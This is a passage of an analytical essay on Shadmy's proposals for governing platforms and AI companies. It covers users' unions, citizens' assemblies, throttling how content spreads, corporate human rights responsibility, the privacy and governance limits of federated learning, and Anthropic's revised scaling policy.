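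Monteiro prefers citizens' assemblies, whose members would reflect the platform's users as a whole. Meta has run three such assemblies, called Community Forums, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. An assembly can represent people who would never attend a union meeting, but Meta held these forums voluntarily and could ignore their advice. Shadmy's legislation would be most useful here, because it could require a company to respond to an assembly even if the company disliked its conclusions.

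Neither a union nor an assembly would represent people who don't use the platform, which is awkward for Shadmy because she wants to protect the public sphere as well as users. Suppose the members of a users' union voted to keep a ranking system they enjoyed, even though it spread rumours about a minority in their town. The people harmed might have no account and no vote. Monteiro accepts that users are not "the people" in a constitutional sense and relies on legislation to address harm to outsiders, as Shadmy's first channel also could.

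### What replaces the strike?

Striking workers give up wages but also deprive their employer of production, whereas a user who stops posting loses contacts and news and has little effect on the platform unless a great many others stop too. Garden warns that without some other source of pressure, legal rights could easily have little practical effect.

YouTube creators tried to apply such pressure after the company tightened its advertising rules in 2017. The rules targeted hateful and misleading videos but also mistakenly cost many other creators their income. A popular German creator started a Facebook group that 15,000 people joined within six weeks, and in 2019 the group formed an alliance with IG Metall, a large German trade union. The alliance asked for clear explanations, a human contact, an independent mediation board and a part in important decisions. Its campaign combined publicity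 with legal complaints, some under European data protection law. YouTube held a few meetings and appears to have changed some policies, but it never signed an agreement. Shadmy's two channels worked together here in a small way, since organised users could threaten the company with complaints under data protection law.

Reddit's volunteer moderators had more leverage because they do work that the company would otherwise have to pay for. In June 2023 they closed thousands of forums to protest new charges for outside developers. The chief executive refused to negotiate, and the company took over at least one large protesting forum. Under Monteiro's scheme, that takeover would breach the agreement between the company and its communities, which could then seek a remedy.

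Users can also press advertisers to leave a platform. More than a thousand companies paused their advertising on Facebook in July 2020, but its revenue still grew that quarter, so this threat is weaker than it seems.

The law could supply the missing pressure. When an American employer and a union deadlock in negotiations, the employer may impose its last offer, which rewards stalling. Garden would reverse this for platforms by forbidding a change until the union agreed, or by sending the dispute to an arbitrator. Delay would then hurt the company by keeping it from launching the product it wanted.

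Monteiro's alternative is collective data portability, which would let a community vote to move to another service and take its shared data along. This seems the closest equivalent to a strike. A group that leaves together keeps many of the contacts that someone leaving alone would lose. Members who disliked the destination could opt out. The threat to leave would work only if a suitable rival existed, so it would probably need help from antitrust law.

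### What stops an organised minority from taking over?

Most users would pay little attention to a union, and a small, determined group could win its elections. Garden acknowledges that such a group might have unusual preferences or even want to use the platform against democracy. Garden replies that a platform's present owner may do the same. That is true, but a union elected by 2% of users could claim to speak for everyone, which an owner cannot do.

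Garden proposes several safeguards:

- Unions would hold regular elections, publish information about their finances and treat all users fairly.
- Platforms could not control the unions, although Garden would consider making them pay a fixed amount per user.
- Advertisers would bargain separately or not at all, because their interests often conflict with those of individual users.
- Unions would have to exclude bots and fake accounts.

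Keeping out fake accounts is harder than Garden suggests, because a union can hardly do it without checking who its members are. A list of verified members would be dangerous for a dissident who posts anonymously. Shadmy and Shany defended anonymous speech in their criticism of the *Adalah* judgment, so a scheme consistent with Shadmy's views would need to confirm that members are real people without recording their names.

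Random selection protects better against organised minorities than elections do, because a group cannot arrange for its members to join an assembly chosen by lot. But assembly members would usually serve briefly and might depend on company staff to explain the technology, while a permanent union could employ its own engineers. The strongest design may be a union that bargains and a randomly chosen assembly that approves or rejects the result, though this would further slow a process that Monteiro already considers too slow.

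### Regulating how content spreads

To address misinformation, Shadmy proposes content traffic regulation, which targets how content spreads through a platform. This approach is attractive because it need not depend on an official finding that a post is false. A platform could leave a rumour online for people who look for it but recommend it to fewer users.

The distinction between deleting speech and reducing its reach matters less in American constitutional law than it might seem to. Keller (2021), in *Amplification and Its Discontents*, examines laws that would restrict recommendations, search results and ranked feeds. Platforms may follow the slogan that free speech is not free reach, but the government generally may not. In *United States v. Playboy* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a law burdening speech because of its content must pass the same test as a law banning it. An order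 to demote false posts about vaccines would therefore face much the same scrutiny as an order to delete them.

Keller also expects platforms to make the same mistakes with demotion as with removal. A company that risks liability for promoting illegal posts will also demote posts whose legality is unclear, and the people who posted them may never find out. If platforms could reliably identify illegal posts, she argues, the law might as well require them to delete those posts. Restricting lawful but harmful posts would be even harder, because somebody would have to define a new category of speech and settle many disputes about it. Keller doubts that any American regulator has the capacity to do this.

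A broader restriction on algorithms would also have drawbacks. R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* points out that Spotify needs algorithms to suggest new artists and AllTrails needs them to match walkers with trails. A law that banned personalised recommendations would remove these services along with the harmful ones.

The best reply is to regulate the speed or volume of online speech regardless of its content. Keller thinks that a "circuit-breaker", a numerical limit on how fast any post can spread, might survive a constitutional challenge, although she considers privacy and competition laws more promising. Tam, in *Protecting Free Speech While Moderating Content on Social Media Platforms*, likewise proposes limiting the volume of online speech through a "time, place, and manner" restriction. American courts accept some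 of these restrictions, such as noise limits at concerts, if they apply regardless of the message, serve an important purpose and leave people other ways to speak.

WhatsApp provides some evidence that such limits work. In April 2020 it began limiting messages that had already been forwarded many times, so that users could send them to only one chat at a time. It later reported a 70% fall in the spread of those messages. The limit applied regardless of content, so WhatsApp did not have to read the messages. But the fall shows only that these messages spread less, not that people believed fewer false things.

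A neutral limit also slows true and urgent posts. The nurse's photograph of an overcrowded emergency ward might hit the same threshold as a forged one, just when the public most needs to see it. Somebody would have to choose the threshold and decide whether to exempt posts about subjects such as election results or flood warnings. A users' union could negotiate the general limit with the platform, but each exemption a government wrote into law would bring back the constitutional problem, because the government would again be choosing which speech may spread quickly.

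## Does the argument extend to AI companies, and should human rights law bind them?

Shadmy designed users' unions and content traffic regulation for companies that carry other people's posts. A company that trains AI models may have no posts to rank, so any lessons for it must come mostly from Shadmy's broader work on what powerful private actors owe to others. That work began with a doctoral project that treated human duties as a complement to the language of human rights, and continued in a handbook chapter, *The Emergence of Responsibility as a Global Scheme of Governance* (2021).

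### Responsibility in place of duty

Shadmy summarised the chapter, under an earlier title, for the University of Münster's *Authors’ Workshop “IRresponsibility in World Politics”* (2019). The summary begins with the many codes, standards and frameworks meant to impose social obligations on companies and foreign states across borders, where accountability is weak. They cover business and human rights, emerging technologies, serious war crimes and environmental hazards, and many of them use the word "responsibility" for what an actor owes. Shadmy sees them all as part of one new way of regulating.

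Shadmy argues that norms of corporate social responsibility are a new form of transnational law, though legal theorists tend to place them outside the law. These norms leave the powerful party wide discretion over how to act, but require it to stay in dialogue with everyone affected and take their views into account. They also depend less on a division of labour settled in advance, because each actor's responsibility follows from its impact on others.

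If a company that offers a chatbot to teenagers had a duty to delete conversations after thirty days, a teenager whose chats were still on the server on day 31 could complain of a breach. Under the kind of responsibility Shadmy describes, the company would consult teenagers, parents and doctors, and then decide for itself how long to keep the chats. In Hohfeld's terms, the teenager would have at most a claim to a hearing, not to any particular outcome.

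Courts have begun to enforce similar norms. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its net carbon emissions by 45% by 2030. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024. It agreed that Shell must limit its emissions, partly because of human rights, but found no basis for imposing a particular percentage. Shell has a legal obligation but wide discretion over how to meet it. This supports Shadmy's claim that such norms can be law, but it also shows that claimants may gain little from them.

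Shadmy acknowledges that relying on responsibility has limitations. It leaves companies wide discretion, which is what Shadmy objects to in Facebook, and a company can hold a dialogue and then do what it had already planned. A users' union might make the dialogue harder to ignore, although that link is an inference from two separate works. Sharing responsibility according to impact also makes it easier for companies to shift it to one another. If a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, the developer and the firm that built the app can blame each other.

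### Building digital rights outside human rights law

Shadmy's study for the Hebrew University project Three Generations of Digital Human Rights treats design, contracts, corporate governance, investment and ethics procedures as ways to serve the interests that digital rights protect. According to Shadmy's project profile, the study also examines how these approaches interact.

Familiar practices show what each track could do. Encryption protects private messages without anyone having to invoke a right to privacy. A hospital's contract can forbid an AI company to train models on patients' records. A company can give a board committee the power to delay a product, a pension fund can refuse to invest in spyware, and an ethics panel can review an experiment before it starts.

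Treaty duties extended to companies would apply to every company they covered, including those that objected, and would ideally give the injured person a remedy. A contract, by contrast, protects mainly the people who sign it, and an investor's pressure ends when the investor sells. But encryption works on the day a company installs it, while a treaty can take decades to negotiate. Legal duties and private measures may also depend on each other, since a company's privacy policy protects people better where consumer law punishes false promises.

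The profile lists the regulation and auditing of AI among Shadmy's research interests. But neither the profile nor the summary of the responsibility chapter contains a call for binding human rights duties on AI developers.

### How far does human rights law reach technology companies?

Yuval Shany, who wrote the *Adalah* analysis with Shadmy, has examined the treaty route more closely. Shany argues that large technology companies are a special case because they operate in too many countries for most states to regulate them and affect an exceptional number of people. He adds that some newer rights depend on abilities that the companies have and most states never had, such as moving a user's data to another service or having a person review a decision made by a company's software.

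Most of the human rights standards that address companies directly are soft law, which guides conduct but is not legally binding. Since 2014 governments have been negotiating a binding treaty on business and human rights. Shany analyses the July 2023 draft, under which states would have to require companies to carry out human rights checks, hold companies liable for abuses and let victims sue in national courts. States would also have to make companies prevent abuses by third parties they control, manage or supervise, which could matter for AI companies because their supply chains are long. But the draft would bind only states, and victims could not bring a company before an international body.

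Meta has gone further voluntarily. In its human rights policy, it promises to honour international principles as far as possible even where they conflict with local law. The Oversight Board tests most removals much as a human rights court would, asking whether the rule was clear and had a legitimate aim, and whether removing the post was necessary and proportionate. In a case about the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan, the board was especially concerned about removals in countries with weak protections for free expression. Shany sees this as a reversal of roles, because the company is expected to correct the state.

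Shany finds this model promising but fragile. Meta controls which of its decisions the board may review and could stop funding it, and no other large technology company has copied or joined it. UN experts also have little leverage. By 2023 the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression had sent at least 14 letters to technology companies about individual complaints, and the companies replied only sporadically.

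Shany's doubts about AI go beyond enforcement. Judges and scholars already have concepts for the removal of a post because it resembles state censorship. An AI system that scores a loan applicant has no obvious parallel in relations between states and individuals, and Shany leaves open whether existing human rights law can deal with it. Companies and UN bodies have also paid more attention to freedom of expression than to limits on automated decisions, which matter more to that applicant. Shany ends by asking whether human rights law is the right "box" for these companies.

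Other critics think the language of human rights may help the companies. Introducing a symposium for Tech Policy Press, Jelena Belic and colleagues cite research suggesting that this language has propped up governments and companies about as often as it has challenged them. One contributor, Dominique Carlon, argues that platforms use human rights to present themselves as intervening rarely and proportionately, while their spam policies let them remove a great deal for commercial reasons. Stefania Di Stefano replies that such criticism relies on an outdated view of international law that strictly separates states from companies and binding from non-binding rules. Di Stefano thinks the non-binding standards could lead to legal change.

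The Dutch and European examples partly support Di Stefano, since national courts and legislatures have turned parts of the soft law into obligations. Direct duties on companies would still raise the problem in the European half of Shadmy's theoretical trap, because a company that must balance free expression against safety also gains recognised authority to decide how. A narrower duty, such as a ban on using medical chats for advertising, would leave the company much less to decide.

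### How federated learning works

Shadmy has also considered changing the technology itself. In *Reimagining Decentralized AI*, Shadmy and Ligett (2024) compare what early researchers on decentralized machine learning hoped for with what current systems offer. Decentralized machine learning trains models without gathering all the data in one place. The best-known method is federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016 with mobile phones in mind.

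In the basic version, training proceeds in rounds:

1. A central server sends the current model to a group of participants, such as phones or hospitals.
2. Each participant trains the model for a while on its own data.
3. Each participant sends back the changed model, or only the changes, and keeps the data.
4. The server averages the results into a new model and starts the next round.

A model consists of numbers called weights. If participant k has nₖ of the n training examples and returns the weight wₖ, the server's new weight is (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ)/n. Suppose a large hospital with 900 scans returns 0.60 for some weight and a small one with 100 scans returns 0.20. The new weight is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.56. If the hospitals counted equally, it would be 0.40. Counting every scan equally is a sensible default, but it means the large hospital mostly determines the model.

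Shadmy and Ligett examine whether such systems can give users privacy and agency, and help companies and civic groups compete and collaborate. For example, a phone could improve its keyboard without uploading anyone's messages, and ten small hospitals could together train a model that none of them could train alone. In their abstract, they conclude that decentralized systems will need both legal and technological developments to realise their "liberating potential". They do not specify those developments there, but more recent research indicates where the problems are.

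### What decentralization leaves in place

Changes to a model can reveal the data it was trained on, even if that data stays on a phone. Suppose the first layer of a model multiplies a record x by a table of weights and adds a constant to each result. After training on that single record, each row of the table changes by some number times x, and the matching constant changes by that same number. Dividing the row's change by the constant's change gives x exactly, unless that number is zero. Training on many records at once blurs the result, but attackers can sometimes still reconstruct part of the data.

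Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, therefore warns in its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* against assuming that the updates or the finished models are anonymous. Secure aggregation and differential privacy are two common defences. In secure aggregation, participants add random numbers that cancel out in the total, so the server can compute only the sum of the updates. Differential privacy adds noise that does not cancel out, which limits what anyone can learn about one person but usually makes the model less accurate.

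The law on federated learning is less settled than the mathematics. Chik and Gamper (2024) note in *Can federated learning solve AI's data privacy problem?* that computer scientists are very interested in the technique but lawyers have hardly analysed it. If an update counts as personal data, a company still needs a legal basis to collect it and must respond to erasure requests. Erasure is difficult because the server has already averaged each person's contribution into the model.

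Federated learning also leaves somebody in charge. According to *The governance of federated learning* (2025), it needs an orchestrator, usually a central server, and questions about how to govern it can deter organisations. Whoever runs the server typically chooses the participants, the training goal and when to stop. People whose phones help train a keyboard have no more say over its suggestions than they would if their messages were stored in a data centre.

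Organisations fare only somewhat better than individuals. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) reports on interviews about "cross-silo" projects, in which organisations such as hospitals or banks train a model together. In larger groups, an "inner circle" of members, typically those with the most technical skill or money invested, makes the decisions. One interviewee said the members outside it are happy to take part because they see the benefits. Members also disagree about privacy and face different local laws, so they depend more on a central coordinator.

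Competition is the hardest of the hopes to fulfil, because developers need more than data. *Federated Learning is a Lens towards a Democratized Future*, a 2026 position paper, notes that the growing need for computing power favours larger players, but defends the original idea of federated learning as a model for a more cooperative and accountable field. Some developers have tried to spread out the computing too. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained a ten-billion-weight language model on machines across three continents. This was a technical advance, though the model was far smaller than the leading ones.

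Full decentralization, with no server and no company in control, would create a different problem for Shadmy's project. Nearly every remedy in the earlier work needs someone to regulate, sue or bargain with. If thousands of anonymous machines run a model that defames someone, there is nobody to correct the error, even though there may be no quasi-sovereign left. Federated learning with a known orchestrator still gives people someone to complain to. Participants could ask for a vote on the training goal, a right to inspect the averaging and a right to leave with a copy of the model.

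### Are AI developers quasi-sovereign?

Shadmy does not describe AI developers as quasi-sovereign, but the argument can be extended to them. The three layers of norms apply fairly well to a chatbot company, which writes a usage policy, designs the interface and trains the model to refuse some requests. The user accepts all of this by contract. Enforcement can even come earlier than on Facebook, which deletes posts after they are written. An appeals board can restore a deleted post, but not a leaflet that was never drafted because a chatbot refused to help.

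The point about users' dependence applies less well to AI companies. People stay on a social network because their friends or customers are there, but someone who dislikes one chatbot can usually open another, or run a freely available model on their own computer. A business that has built its products around one model would find it harder to switch. Chatbot conversations are also usually private, so a chatbot that refuses a request doesn't remove anything from public debate. But if a few models answered most people's political questions, they could still influence that debate.

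Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, offer a broader account of power that fits AI companies better. They distinguish three kinds:

- Instrumental power is direct influence, as when a company lobbies a legislator or uses AI to control its employees.
- Structural power comes from a company's position, for example its hold on scarce computing resources.
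- Discursive power affects what people want, trust and regard as normal.

A company could have little power over its users, who can leave, and still have great structural power over people who have never used its products. Shadmy's concept describes a company's power over users better than its power over non-users.

Srivastava and Bullock also doubt that technology companies will replace states. They expect governments to seek sovereignty over AI, as the European Union does when it regulates foreign companies, and sovereignty through AI, by relying on private companies for abilities they lack. The same government may do both. Prosecutors in the *Adalah* case relied on a private company in a similar way, on a smaller scale, when they used Facebook's rules to get posts taken down that they had no statutory power to remove.

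### Anthropic's promise to pause

A decision by the AI developer Anthropic tests the concept further. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose the ability to do useful safety research. The new version still committed Anthropic to publishing risk reports, and separately set out what the company thought the whole industry should do.

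Even if Anthropic was right about its rivals, a promise to pause had to withstand competition, because a company that will stop only when its rivals stop has promised little more than to follow them.

The case looks like quasi-sovereign power in one respect. Anthropic wrote the rule, judged its own compliance and repealed the rule when it no longer approved of it. People outside Anthropic had relied on the promise but had no right to enforce it, much as Facebook's users have rights that Facebook can withdraw. On the republican view of freedom, this dependence is a problem however good Anthropic's intentions are.

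The comparison fails in another respect, since a sovereign that wanted a pause could order everyone in its territory to stop. Anthropic said it dropped the promise because it could not make its rivals stop. The policy also governed the company's own conduct more than its users', so a users' union would be a poor remedy. Customers might prefer to get a better model sooner while the risks fell on everyone else.

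Shadmy's account of responsibility fits the episode better. Anthropic had wide discretion, used it and explained itself to the people affected. Since January 2026, a California law has required such explanations. Large AI developers must publish their safety frameworks, follow them and justify any material change, but they may still weaken the frameworks.

Human rights law could support a stronger rule without binding Anthropic directly. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee said that states must protect people's lives against reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. If a government concluded that training a certain kind of model posed such a threat, it could forbid every developer in its jurisdiction to train such models without adequate safeguards. That would answer Anthropic's objection about domestic rivals, but its objection about foreign rivals would remain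 until other governments did the same.
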